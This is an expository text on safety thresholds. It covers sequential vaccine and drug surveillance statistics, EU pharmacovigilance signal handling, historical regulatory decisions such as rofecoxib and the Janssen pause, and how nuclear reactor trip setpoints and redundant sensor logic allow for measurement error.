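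The team tested their system on vaccines whose risks they already knew, replaying old records week by week as if they were arriving live. Suling and Pigeot report that the replay detected the bowel problem after only 2,589 doses of rotavirus vaccine. Earlier trials had led the team to expect fewer fever-related seizures with the newer, acellular whooping-cough vaccine than with the older whole-cell one, but the replay showed the opposite.

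Davis thinks the most likely explanation is that the health plans had become better at collecting data. They recorded more seizures in later years, when children were getting the newer vaccine. Once the team adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine looked safer, as expected. The team noticed the problem because they knew roughly what the answer should be, which nobody would know for a brand-new vaccine.

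Negative controls let researchers look for such errors without knowing whether the vaccine causes the suspected harm. The vaccine can't plausibly cause these outcomes, so any apparent effect on them comes from chance or a fault in the comparison. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, used 93 of them, including bruised toes and hepatitis C, to study the H1N1 swine flu vaccine in American health records from 2009 and 2010.

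They then used the controls to correct the test, a procedure called empirical calibration. Let b be the logarithm of the estimated rate ratio and s its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance. An ordinary test divides b by s. The negative controls provide two more numbers, the average bias m and its spread v, and the calibrated test uses

z = (b − m) / √(s² + v²)

Suppose that an illness is 1.5 times as common after vaccination as expected, with s = 0.2. The ordinary test gives 2.0, which is above the 1.64 needed for a flag at the 5% level. If the controls show an average bias of 0.1 with a spread of v = 0.2, the calibrated test gives only 1.1. More data will shrink s but not v, so z could never rise above 1.53, and the calibrated test could not flag an observed 50% increase however many people had the vaccine.

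For repeated testing, Schuemie and colleagues simulated a harmless vaccine many times with biases of the size the controls had revealed, and chose MaxSPRT's critical value to suit. They tested the H1N1 data in nine monthly rounds with two kinds of comparison. The historical one used illness rates from the previous year. The self-controlled one compared each person's weeks after vaccination with the rest of that person's year. Every flag in this table is a false alarm:

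| Correction | Historical comparison | Self-controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With the historical comparison, bias was a bigger problem than repeated testing. MaxSPRT, which corrects only for repeated testing, still left more than three times the intended rate of false alarms. The self-controlled comparison needed hardly any correction, though its percentages differ by only a few outcomes out of 93.

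The historical comparison is also widely used. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer staff, found it in 14 of 18 recent vaccine studies. The review also describes an early flag for Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after the shingles vaccine Shingrix. The risk at first looked five times higher than normal, but the increase did not last. Such flags can arise because the first people to get a vaccine tend to be in poorer health than those who get it later.

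The H1N1 results cannot show how many real harms calibration would hide, because none of the outcomes studied was a real harm of the vaccine. Schuemie and colleagues left out known harms because few vaccines have well-established ones and doctors already take steps to prevent those. In their simulations, calibration often increased the number of misses. Calibration also assumes that the bias for a suspected harm resembles the biases for the controls. They call this "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias.

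### Records that change after the test

Health records can change after analysts have tested them, as when a doctor revises a diagnosis or an auditor strikes out an insurance claim. In Silva and Maro's example, all four cases fell in the first period and raised a flag. If one of them is later moved to the second period, only three of the four remain in the first, and chance alone would put at least three there 11.1% of the time.

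Many teams freeze the data at each test, even if corrections arrive later. Silva and Maro instead raise the threshold from the start to allow for a chosen number of mistaken cases. In one set of simulations with a nominal 5% limit on false alarms, three mistaken cases pushed the rate to 17.0%, and allowing for three brought it back to 4.7%. But if the allowance was unnecessary, it lengthened the average wait before detecting a real doubling of risk by almost half.

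The method was also tried on real data about a product with a known harm. The usual threshold was 16 cases among treated patients, and there were exactly 16, so the first test correctly raised a flag. Allowing for one mistake increased the threshold to 17, which would have delayed the flag until a later test.

### COVID-19 vaccines in Korea

South Korea had no system of this kind during its COVID-19 vaccination campaign. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined what one would have found. They linked the national vaccination register to insurance claims for more than 43 million people and ran MaxSPRT on the data as they stood at the end of each month. They looked for heart attacks, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), and used colonic diverticulitis,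 an intestinal condition, as a negative control. They took the expected numbers from 2018 or 2019, whichever year had the lower rate, which made flags more likely.

The first flag for myocarditis came on 30 September 2021, among people aged 18 to 39 who had received mRNA vaccines. There had been 11 cases after first doses, compared with about 1.6 expected, and 7 after second doses, compared with about 0.8 expected. The Korean disease control agency recognised the link on 14 March 2022, more than five months later. For protein-based vaccines, the first flags came in June 2022, each based on two cases, and the agency acted that December. The first flags for anaphylaxis came in April 2021, but the agency had accepted anaphylaxis as a risk from the start of the campaign. There were no flags for heart attacks or diverticulitis.

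The myocarditis result is encouraging, but a live system might not have gained five months. Jeong and colleagues note that insurance claims can take three months, and sometimes more than six, to become available. Korean doctors had also seen foreign reports of myocarditis before most young people were vaccinated. Those reports may have led them to diagnose it more often, which would have strengthened the flags.

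Jeong and colleagues corrected for repeated testing within each group but not for the number of groups. Four outcomes, four age groups and nine combinations of vaccine type and dose make up to 144 series, so chance alone could have produced about seven flags. There were 21, all for myocarditis or anaphylaxis, which is hard to attribute to chance. Bias is harder to rule out, because two of the anaphylaxis flags disappeared after an adjustment for seasonal changes, and a single negative control such as diverticulitis could not show whether doctors had become unusually alert to myocarditis.

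## From a statistical flag to a regulator's decision

Regulators do not have to act on a flag. In the European Union, a series of checks first eliminates most flags. The few that remain go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the expert committee that recommends what to do about a medicine. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the steps, and EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) explains how the work is currently divided.

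| Step | Who decides | Question | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | EMA for medicines with a single EU-wide licence, national authorities for the rest | Does this drug and event deserve a closer look? | Screening at least every six months |
| Validation | Whoever found the signal | Is there enough evidence of a new link to justify more work? | None fixed |
| Confirmation | The PRAC member responsible for the medicine, or a lead country | Does the committee need to discuss it? | 30 days |
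| Prioritisation | PRAC | How urgent is it, and what further evidence is needed? | End of the meeting that discusses it |
| Assessment | PRAC | Is there a new or changed risk? | Usually two months for the company to send data and 60 days to assess them |
| Recommendation | PRAC, with a second committee endorsing action on EU-wide licences | What should happen? | Publication within a month |

### Checking the flag

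Reviewers begin with lists of drug and event combinations from the EudraVigilance database. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 14,555 such lists for 2,799 substances in one year, just over half of them monthly. Reviewers can skip a combination that crosses the statistical threshold and examine one that does not. EMA also keeps a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause. Reviewers give reports of these conditions special attention regardless of the statistics, according to EMA's *Signal management*.

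To validate a signal, someone has to read the reports behind it, remove duplicates and check whether the product information already mentions the reaction. A causal link is more credible if the reaction began soon after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and came back when the patient started again. It is less credible if another illness or medicine could explain the reaction.

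Many reports lack these details. Brajdih Čendak (2025), in *Quality of Reports on Drug Toxicity in Eudravigilance*, scored 500 reports of drug poisoning for completeness and accuracy, and the average was 11.6 out of 25. About 78% did not make clear how long after taking the drug the patient fell ill. In 56%, the suspected drugs included some that the patient was merely taking at the same time or had received to treat the poisoning. Poisonings are especially hard to assess and one physician did all the scoring, so the result may not hold for other kinds of report.

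The PRAC member or lead country then has 30 days to decide whether to confirm a validated signal. Confirmation means that the committee should spend time on the signal, and does not imply that the drug caused the harm. The member or country can decline if another procedure already covers the problem, if it was reviewed earlier and little has changed, or if the evidence is too weak.

PRAC sets the timetable according to how severe and reversible the reaction is, how many people take the drug, and what would happen to patients who stopped taking it. It usually asks the company that developed the original product for all its relevant data. The standard periods for confirming a signal, submitting data and assessing it add up to about five months, not counting waits between meetings or further rounds of questions.

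When they need to, regulators can send one another a rapid alert before the next meeting and take protective measures before an assessment is complete. Companies should report a problem that needs urgent attention within three working days. EMA asks them to use this route only for real emergencies, so that less pressing notices do not overload it.

### One signal from start to finish

*Signal management and risk minimization strategy* (Valdiserra, Mores and colleagues, 2023) follows a signal for obinutuzumab, a leukaemia drug. In December 2020, the Italian authorities found four reports linking it to disseminated intravascular coagulation, in which clots form throughout the bloodstream and can leave the patient prone to bleeding. The reporting odds ratio was 214, with a lower bound of 77.

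All four reports behind those seemingly overwhelming numbers came from one haematologist at one hospital in Rome. None of the patients had symptoms. The disorder showed up only in blood tests, and it cleared without treatment. Leukaemia can cause the same disorder, which made the drug's role harder to establish.

The timing was more persuasive, because leukaemia usually disturbs clotting over a long period and these patients' results changed within a day of an infusion. Earlier research had found that the drug triggers the release of inflammatory proteins, which can activate clotting and reach their highest levels on the first day of treatment. The Italian reviewers found three more reports in EudraVigilance and one published case. They rated the drug's role in each of their own four cases as only "possible", but still validated the signal.

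Sweden's PRAC member confirmed it, and the committee accepted the disorder as a possible side effect. The drug stayed on sale, but in February 2022, 14 months after the flag, the disorder was added to the list of side effects in the product information, along with a warning about managing patients.

### What companies must do

Drug companies hold much of the evidence, and the EU rules on how they should use the public database have changed. A 2012 regulation required them to monitor the database, EudraVigilance, and notify regulators of any signal they validated there. From 2018, a pilot applied this duty to a limited list of substances. According to EMA, companies had sent only 61 separate notifications by the end of 2025, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one.

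The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) ended the pilot. Since August 2025, every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area has had to monitor the database and use it together with its other sources. The regulation also removed companies' duty to notify regulators of each validated signal.

EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) lets companies decide whether to search the database for new signals or use it mainly to check signals from elsewhere, and how often to look, in proportion to the risk. They must still keep their product information up to date, cover signals in their periodic safety reports to regulators, and report urgent problems immediately. The change spares regulators many mostly useless notices. It also makes them more dependent on each company's judgement about its own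 product, although regulators still screen the same database themselves.

### From watching to withdrawal

PRAC's mildest response is to continue routine monitoring, as it did in 2025 after reviewing reports of ruptured spleens in people taking dabigatran, a blood thinner. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for more data or tell the company to run a study.

The usual regulatory action is a change to the product information. The changes in 2025 ranged from a mention of eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib to a new warning about encephalitis (brain inflammation) with chickenpox vaccines. When doctors need to change what they do, the committee can add educational material or a direct letter, as it did for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells.

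The next step is to restrict a medicine's use. A regulator can rule it out for certain patients or limit what doctors may prescribe it for, and can impose urgent restrictions while a review continues. For the most serious concerns, PRAC can recommend a referral, a formal EU-wide review of whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. In 2025, reports of elderly people needing hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine led to a referral. A referral can end with the licence being suspended, which stops sales until the company resolves the problem, or permanently withdrawn. A company can also choose to take its product off the market.

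Regulators need less proof for the milder responses, because adding a line to a leaflet does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, while suspending a useful medicine can harm the patients who depend on it.

### How many signals survive

EMA's own staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, about two thirds of them from EudraVigilance and most of the rest from scientific literature. This is what had happened to them by the end of the year:

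| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed at validation | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
| Still under review | 175 | 14.6% |
| Sent to PRAC | 33 | 2.7% |

National authorities supplied another 27 signals, so the committee assessed 60. It recommended a change to the product information for 26 and routine monitoring for 12. One led to the chikungunya referral, and 21 were unresolved at the end of the year. Of the 39 with an outcome, 27 (69%) led to action. If EMA's 33 signals had the same mix of outcomes as all 60, between 15 and 23 of the original 1,201, or 1% to 2%, would lead to action.

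As with the Uppsala centre's figures, a closed signal is not necessarily a false alarm, since the evidence may just be too weak so far. The 2025 regulation therefore directs authorities to pay special attention if new signals about a medicine follow one they declined to confirm.

Richer data do not necessarily produce better flags. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that searched British primary-care records, which cover patients whether or not anyone suspects a side effect. Reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals and closed more than 400 at validation. They fully assessed a few of the rest and found inappropriate prescriptions and delayed diagnoses, but no new side effects. Another European project found more false positives in a network of health records than in a collection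 of side-effect reports. A doctor who files a report has already judged that the drug might be to blame, and ordinary health records lack that filter.

Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, looked at what distinguishes the signals that lead to a label change. They compared 101 that did so between 2012 and 2016 with 71 that PRAC closed without action. Four characteristics made a change more likely after adjustment for the others:

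| Characteristic | Odds ratio for a label change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from at least three types of source | 7.8 | 1.5 to 40.1 |
| Serious event | 4.2 | 1.3 to 13.9 |
| Plausible mechanism | 3.9 | 1.9 to 8.0 |
| Drug no more than five years old | 3.9 | 1.2 to 12.7 |

Of the 20 signals with three or more sources, 18 led to a change, but 20 signals are too few for a precise estimate. The result for mechanism rests on more cases. When the assessment discussed a plausible way for the drug to cause the harm, 73% of signals led to a change, compared with 39% of the others.

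Disproportionate reporting made no detectable difference to whether a signal led to a label change. Of the signals that had it, 56% led to a change, compared with 60% of those that did not. The statistic may still be useful for detection, because reviewers had discarded the weak signals before the committee saw them, and a measure that helps to select candidates can be a poor guide to choosing among those selected. The outcome studied was also the committee's decision, which may differ from the drug's actual effect, since a convincing mechanism could sway experts even when the drug is harmless.

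### The Janssen vaccine pause of 2021

The European timetable suits the routine signals that make up most of the work. But regulators sometimes have to respond within days, or decide whether to wait for a better study. Three well-known decisions of this kind had very different outcomes. The figures given here for them are commonly cited but still need checking against the original documents.

On 13 April 2021, US health authorities recommended pausing use of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine. They knew of six women aged 18 to 48 who had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low platelet levels, within about two weeks of vaccination. One had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, which meant less than one reported case per million doses.

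Six cases would often be weak evidence, but this combination of clots and low platelets is extremely rare. European regulators had also just linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. Speed also mattered because heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make the condition worse.

The pause lasted ten days. By then, the authorities had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, among about eight million doses. Three of the women had died. The rate was about seven per million among women aged 18 to 49 and much lower among older women. The authorities estimated that a million doses given to the younger group would prevent roughly 300 hospital admissions for COVID-19, and they allowed vaccination to resume with a warning.

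Defenders of the pause argue that it brought further cases to light, taught doctors how to treat them and showed the public that safety monitoring worked. It also sacrificed fairly little protection, since Janssen's vaccine made up less than 5% of US doses and other vaccines were available. Critics reply that a warning to doctors could have achieved most of this without stopping vaccination while COVID-19 was killing hundreds of Americans a day. They also blame the pause for damaging confidence. Demand for the Janssen vaccine fell afterwards, but the wider effect is hard to isolate because vaccination in general was slowing as the most willing people had already had their doses.

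Later evidence supported the flagged link. In May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another. Even so, a warning in April 2021 could have been the better response to the flag.

### The contraceptive pill warning of 1995

In October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned doctors about contraceptive pills containing desogestrel or gestodene. Three studies, not yet published, suggested that these pills carried about twice the risk of clots in the veins compared with older pills. Around 1.5 million British women were taking them. The committee advised doctors to prefer other pills for most women and told women not to stop taking theirs suddenly.

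The risk was small in absolute terms. The committee estimated that about 15 in every 100,000 women on the older pills would have a clot each year, compared with 30 on the newer ones and about 60 in every 100,000 pregnancies. If all 1.5 million women had switched to an older pill, there would have been about 225 fewer clots a year, only a few of them fatal.

Many women stopped taking the pill. Abortions in England and Wales rose by about 13,000 in 1996, or roughly 9%, after several years of decline, and births rose too. The timing makes the warning the most likely cause of much of the increase. But national totals cannot show how many of the women who had abortions had stopped taking the pill because of the warning, so 13,000 is only an estimate of its effect.

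Defenders point out that the committee was right that the newer pills carried a higher risk. Later research has generally found more clots with them, though often less than twice as many. Women also had a legitimate interest in knowing about a risk they could avoid by changing brands. Critics object mainly to how the warning reached women. News reports stressed the doubling more than the 15 extra cases per 100,000, and many patients heard the news before their doctors received the letter.

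The protective action was a change of pill, which is almost no burden in itself, but the resulting harm depended on what women did once they were frightened. A regulator using the cost-loss rule would have needed to count unwanted pregnancies as a harm of acting, even though the official advice was meant to avoid them.

### The late withdrawal of rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck began selling as Vioxx in 1999, was designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In 2000, the VIGOR trial compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Serious stomach problems were about half as common with rofecoxib, but 0.4% of the people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen.

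The result might mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation, but the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which was right. The FDA added the heart findings to the product information in 2002, and rofecoxib remained on sale.

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial of about 2,600 people that was testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. It did have a placebo group, and people taking rofecoxib had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004, almost four years after VIGOR was published.

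The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They multiplied the increase in risk seen in trials by the number of people taking the drug, so the total depends on assumptions about dose and about how many of those people would have had heart disease anyway. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

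Critics argue that the evidence was already strong enough in 2000. A pooled analysis of trials, published shortly after the withdrawal, found that a clear excess of heart attacks was visible by the end of 2000. Merck's defenders reply that the naproxen explanation was reasonable at the time and that the drug spared some patients dangerous stomach bleeding. In 2005, a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that rofecoxib could return to the market, but it never did.

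The naproxen explanation was a reason for doubt, but a weak reason to leave millions of people on rofecoxib while waiting for an answer from a trial designed for another purpose. Regulators could have restricted the drug to patients at high risk of stomach bleeding and low risk of heart disease, and required a placebo-controlled trial of its effects on the heart.

A randomised trial is usually much stronger evidence than six case reports, yet the vaccine pause came within weeks of the first cases. The kind of harm involved partly explains this. Norén and colleagues give heart attacks as an example of an event that is particularly hard to attribute to a drug, because so many people have them anyway. Doctors had reason to suspect the vaccine when a young woman had brain clots and low platelets, but little reason to suspect a painkiller when an older patient with arthritis had a heart attack,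 even though rofecoxib probably harmed far more people than the vaccine did.

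## How reactor shutdown settings allow for measurement error

The doubts about rofecoxib lasted almost four years, but a nuclear reactor can damage its fuel within seconds. An automatic reactor protection system therefore shuts the reactor down without waiting for a human.

At Fort Calhoun, a plant in Nebraska that has since closed, the system measured the reactor's power, the flow of cooling water, the water level and pressure in the steam generators, and several other conditions. A reading outside the permitted range tripped the reactor. In most plants of this type, a trip or a power failure cuts the current to electromagnets that hold up the control rods. The rods then fall into the core, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

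The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, which sets out Fort Calhoun's operating rules, explains why one trip responds directly to neutrons. Some power surges are too fast for pressure and temperature instruments to detect, and an operator watching those instruments would be even slower.

### From the safety limit to the setting

Under 10 CFR 50.36, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* rule, every US reactor licence includes safety limits on important quantities, such as pressure, to protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operator must shut it down and cannot restart it until the NRC agrees. Any automatic setting for a quantity with a safety limit must trigger protective action early enough to correct the problem before the quantity exceeds that limit.

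The rule gives no numbers, so engineers get them from accident calculations. They simulate an event, such as control rods moving out of the core when they should not, and assume the trip occurs at a particular value, called the analytical limit. That value must be below the safety limit because power or pressure can keep rising while the signal travels and the rods drop. *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (Arnholt, 2011), which describes a method for a small reactor called mPower, also leaves room between the two limits for errors in the simulation.

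The calculations normally ignore instrument error, according to guidance from the International Society of Automation, or ISA (2000). The actual setting, or setpoint, therefore has to be further from danger than the analytical limit. The high-power trip at Point Beach, a plant in Wisconsin, is an example. The figures come from NextEra Energy's *License Amendment Request 261, Supplement 3* (2009), an application to run the plant at higher power.

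| Value | Meaning | Share of full power |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Beyond this, a barrier may fail | No single figure, because fuel damage also depends on coolant temperature and pressure |
| Analytical limit | Where the accident calculation assumes a trip | 116% |
| Allowable value | The highest setting that a periodic check may find | 109% |
| Setpoint | Where technicians set the trip | 107% |
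| Normal operation | The top of the usual range | 100% |

The gap between the analytical limit and the setpoint protects against shutting down too late, and the gap between the setpoint and normal operation protects against shutting down needlessly. Moving the setpoint widens one gap and narrows the other, so choosing it involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that a drug regulator faces when choosing a threshold.

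### Combining the errors

An instrument can be wrong for several reasons at once. It may have been slightly inaccurate when new, its readings may have drifted since the last calibration, and the equipment used to calibrate it has errors of its own. Adding the largest plausible value of every error would be safe but wasteful, because independent errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction. Engineers instead square the independent errors, add the squares and take the square root:

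U = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) + B

Here U is the total allowance, each e is the size of one random error, and B is the total of the biases. Independent errors of 3 and 4 units combine to 5 instead of 7. A bias always pushes the reading the same way, so engineers add it in full. They also add up random errors that share a cause before squaring the sum.

The setpoint must be at least U below the analytical limit for a quantity that becomes dangerous as it rises, and at least U above the limit for one that becomes dangerous as it falls.

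Omaha Public Power District's *Response to Additional Request for Information* (2003) works through an example of the second kind of trip at Fort Calhoun. A sharp fall in steam pressure may mean that the steam generators are drawing too much heat from the reactor's cooling water. Cooler water generally slows neutrons more effectively, which can increase the reactor's power. The accident analysis assumed a trip at 478 pounds per square inch (psi).

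The signal passes through a pressure transmitter, a module that selects the lower of the readings from two steam generators, and a unit that trips when the pressure is too low. Their errors combine as follows:

| Source of error | Size (psi) | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the three devices | 9.6 | 92.8 |
| Drift between calibrations | 9.3 | 87.4 |
| Calibration equipment | 8.8 | 77.6 |
| Changes in temperature | 6.1 | 37.6 |
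| Changes in power supply | 5.3 | 27.6 |
| **Total of the squares** | | **322.9** |

The square root of 322.9 is 18.0, so the lowest acceptable setpoint was 478 + 18 = 496 psi. Adding the five sizes directly would have given an allowance of about 39 psi and a setpoint of 517 psi. The plant's licence required at least 500 psi, and technicians had set the trip at 507.5 psi.

Each entry in the table comes from its own calculation. The manufacturer expected the transmitter to drift by 0.4% of its 1,000 psi range each year, or 4 psi. Technicians calibrated it every 18 months but could be up to 25% late, so the engineers allowed for 22.5 months of drift, or 7.5 psi. The trip unit contributed 5.6 psi, and the two errors combined to 9.3 psi.

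The calibration entry includes errors with a shared cause. Technicians used the same voltmeter at three points, so if it read high at one, it would read high at all three. The engineers therefore added the voltmeter's three 2 psi errors to get 6 psi. Treating the errors as independent would have given only 3.5 psi.

The calculation applied no bias. It left out a possible 3 psi effect from containment building pressure because including it would have made the setpoint less cautious. A 3 psi bias in the dangerous direction would have raised the total allowance from 18 to 21 psi, while an independent random error of the same size would have raised it only to 18.2 psi.

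### How much confidence regulators require

No allowance can cover every conceivable error. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard known as 95/95. The standard requires engineers to be 95% confident that the range allowed for each random error covers at least 95% of the errors the instrument will make.

The second 95% accounts for small samples. If engineers knew the spread of a normally distributed error exactly, a range of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average would cover 95% of cases. If they had to estimate the spread, they would need about 3.4 standard deviations with ten measurements, or about 2.2 with 100, to be 95% confident of covering the same share. If there are too few data for a statistical estimate, the standard requires a cautious upper bound and a written justification for it.

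A 95% range leaves out 5% of errors, and only half of those would delay the trip. At the minimum setpoint of 496 psi, a Fort Calhoun channel would therefore have tripped below 478 psi about 2.5% of the time. At the actual setting of 507.5 psi, the chance was roughly 1 in 2,000, assuming normally distributed errors. A late trip would not necessarily have caused damage, because there was further margin between the analytical limit and the safety limit.

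However, the calculation of the 18 psi allowance assumed normal conditions around the instruments and left out the extra error an accident could cause. Arnholt's method includes the effects of heat and radiation on instruments that must keep working during an accident.

### Checking for drift

An allowance for drift is valid only if instruments drift no more than expected, so technicians test them regularly. They apply a known input and record where the channel trips, which is the as-found value. They then adjust the channel if necessary and record its final trip point, which is the as-left value. At Fort Calhoun, the calculation supported leaving the transmitter within 5.5 psi of its correct reading and accepting an as-found error of up to about 10 psi.

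The limits for these tests apply in both directions. A channel that has drifted towards tripping too early poses no immediate danger, but an unexpectedly large change may mean the instrument is failing. The rules that NextEra Energy proposed for Point Beach would require staff to evaluate any channel found outside its tolerance before returning it to service, and to declare it inoperable if they could not reset it to within the as-left tolerance.

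Arnholt treats a channel that has drifted beyond its tolerance as degraded but still usable once technicians have reset it. If the channel has also passed the allowable value, it needs an investigation into whether it could still have done its job. If the automatic system is found not to work as required, the operator must take appropriate action under the Code of Federal Regulations, which may include shutting the reactor down. The operator must also notify the NRC and record the cause.

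Sources disagree somewhat about how drift accumulates. In an NRC example, a transmitter drifts by up to 0.25% of its range in six months and goes 24 months between calibrations. If it keeps drifting in the same direction, the total could reach 1%. If each six-month change is independent, the square-root rule gives 0.5%. Arnholt uses the square-root rule, while the Fort Calhoun calculation assumed steady drift in one direction.

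A large estimate of drift is cautious when engineers choose a setpoint, because it leaves more room for error, but lax when they test an instrument, because it allows a faulty one to pass. The standard that the NRC endorses therefore favours larger estimates for the setpoint and smaller ones for the test. The Fort Calhoun engineers similarly warned that the plant's generous calibration tolerances could hide signs of a failing instrument.

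The engineers also found that the licence limit was too close to the actual setting. The two were only 7.5 psi apart, but the calculation allowed for changes of up to 16.1 psi between calibrations, so a channel could break the licence limit and still trip well above 478 psi. They suggested lowering the licence limit, since the safety analysis left room to do so.

According to the NRC's *Issue 3*, strict reporting requirements once produced so many reports of drifting setpoints that the agency took up drift as a general safety issue. The reports also gave plants a reason to reduce drift or allow for it properly. Some of the reported problems were real. In its 2021 guidance, the NRC describes older plants whose allowable values did not come from a consistent analysis of instrument error, and says that inadequate allowances led to operating problems.

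### What extra margin costs

A setpoint far from the analytical limit may be so close to normal operation that harmless fluctuations trip the reactor. A needless trip interrupts electricity production and causes rapid changes in temperature and pressure that wear out equipment. The plant must then remove the heat that the fuel continues to produce.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. To make the valve open less often, plants with similar reactors raised its opening pressure from 2,255 to 2,450 psi and lowered the pressure at which the reactor automatically shut down from 2,355 to 2,300 psi. They also made the reactor shut down as soon as certain other equipment failed, such as the turbine when the reactor was above 20% power.

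These changes protected the valve but made it harder for the plants to keep running through minor problems. The plants' owners, the B&W Owners Group (1985), reported that the average number of trips from the affected causes had doubled. Before the changes, one plant had handled 47 disturbances in five and a half years by automatically changing its power, without a trip. Afterward, the loss of one of two main feedwater pumps nearly always shut a reactor down.

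The owners wanted to restore the 2,355 psi setting. In a slow disturbance, with pressure rising by 1 or 2 psi per second, the extra 55 psi would give an operator another 30 to 60 seconds to find and correct the fault. The group judged that the higher setting could probably have prevented 12 of 47 high-pressure trips. If the plants had also raised the power level above which a turbine failure trips the reactor, they could have avoided another 12 trips. Together, these changes would have reduced the average from 5.3 to 4.6 trips per plant per year.

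The owners had a commercial interest in fewer shutdowns, and whether an operator would have prevented a particular trip is a matter of judgement. Their safety case was stronger. They estimated that the valve would open in about 1 in 100,000 high-pressure trips at the higher setting. The estimate in an earlier analysis was about 1 in 4,500, which was still far below the NRC's limit of 5%.

Plants can also reduce needless trips without accepting more late ones. More accurate instruments need a smaller allowance, so engineers can move the setpoint further from normal operation. Better statistical methods can have the same effect. *Application of statistical combination of uncertainties to the Three Mile Island unit 1 trip*, a study involving the plant's operator, argued that typical settings could be unduly restrictive because of how the safety analysis handled uncertainty.

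Fort Calhoun also had a high-power trip whose setting changed with the reactor's output. Over most of the operating range, the setting could be no more than 10 percentage points above the current power, so a reactor at 50% would trip at 60% or below. The setting fell automatically when power fell, but an operator had to raise it when power increased. This gave much earlier protection at low power than a fixed setting of 109% would have.

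### What the method presupposes

The method needs a known physical limit. Engineers can test how much heat and pressure fuel and pipes withstand, so they can say what the setting is meant to prevent and how far the setting is from the limit.

They also need to calculate how an accident would reach that limit. At Three Mile Island, high pressure tripped the reactor within seconds, as intended. Much of the core melted anyway, because coolant escaped through the stuck valve and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The trip stopped the chain reaction, but a correct setpoint could not protect the fuel from a loss of coolant that continued after the shutdown.

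Finally, the instruments' errors have to be measurable. Fort Calhoun's technicians could apply a known pressure to a transmitter and compare it with the reading, using test equipment checked against standards at least four times as accurate. The engineers still had to use some judgement, and treated errors as random and independent unless they had a reason not to. But without a trustworthy reference, they would have had no sound basis for the 18 psi allowance, and an undetected bias could have been larger than the allowance.

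## Requiring several sensors to agree, and counting unplanned shutdowns

A well-chosen setpoint doesn't help if the sensor has failed. A stuck pressure transmitter may show normal pressure during an accident, and a loose connection may produce a dangerous reading when the reactor is running normally. Reactors therefore have several sensors for each important quantity. A common design has four channels, each with its own sensor, and shuts the reactor down when at least two of the readings pass the setpoint. Engineers call this kind of rule coincidence logic.

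### How agreement reduces both errors

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of firing when there is none, and the channels fail independently. Under a two-out-of-four rule, the system misses a danger only if three or four channels miss it. There are four ways to pick the three that fail, so the chance is

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about 4 in a million. A false trip needs at least two channels to fire wrongly. There are six possible pairs, so the chance is

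6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

or about 0.06%. The same method gives the figures for other rules:

| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of missing a danger | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel on its own | 1% | 1% |
| One out of four | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |
| Two out of four | 4 in a million | 0.06% |
| Three out of four | 0.06% | 4 in a million |
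| Four out of four | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

Requiring two out of four channels to agree gives about 2,500 times fewer misses and 17 times fewer false trips than a single channel. Moving a setpoint can't reduce both kinds of error, but adding channels can, because they supply new evidence and so give the system a better receiver operating characteristic curve. The number of channels that must agree determines where the system operates on that curve.

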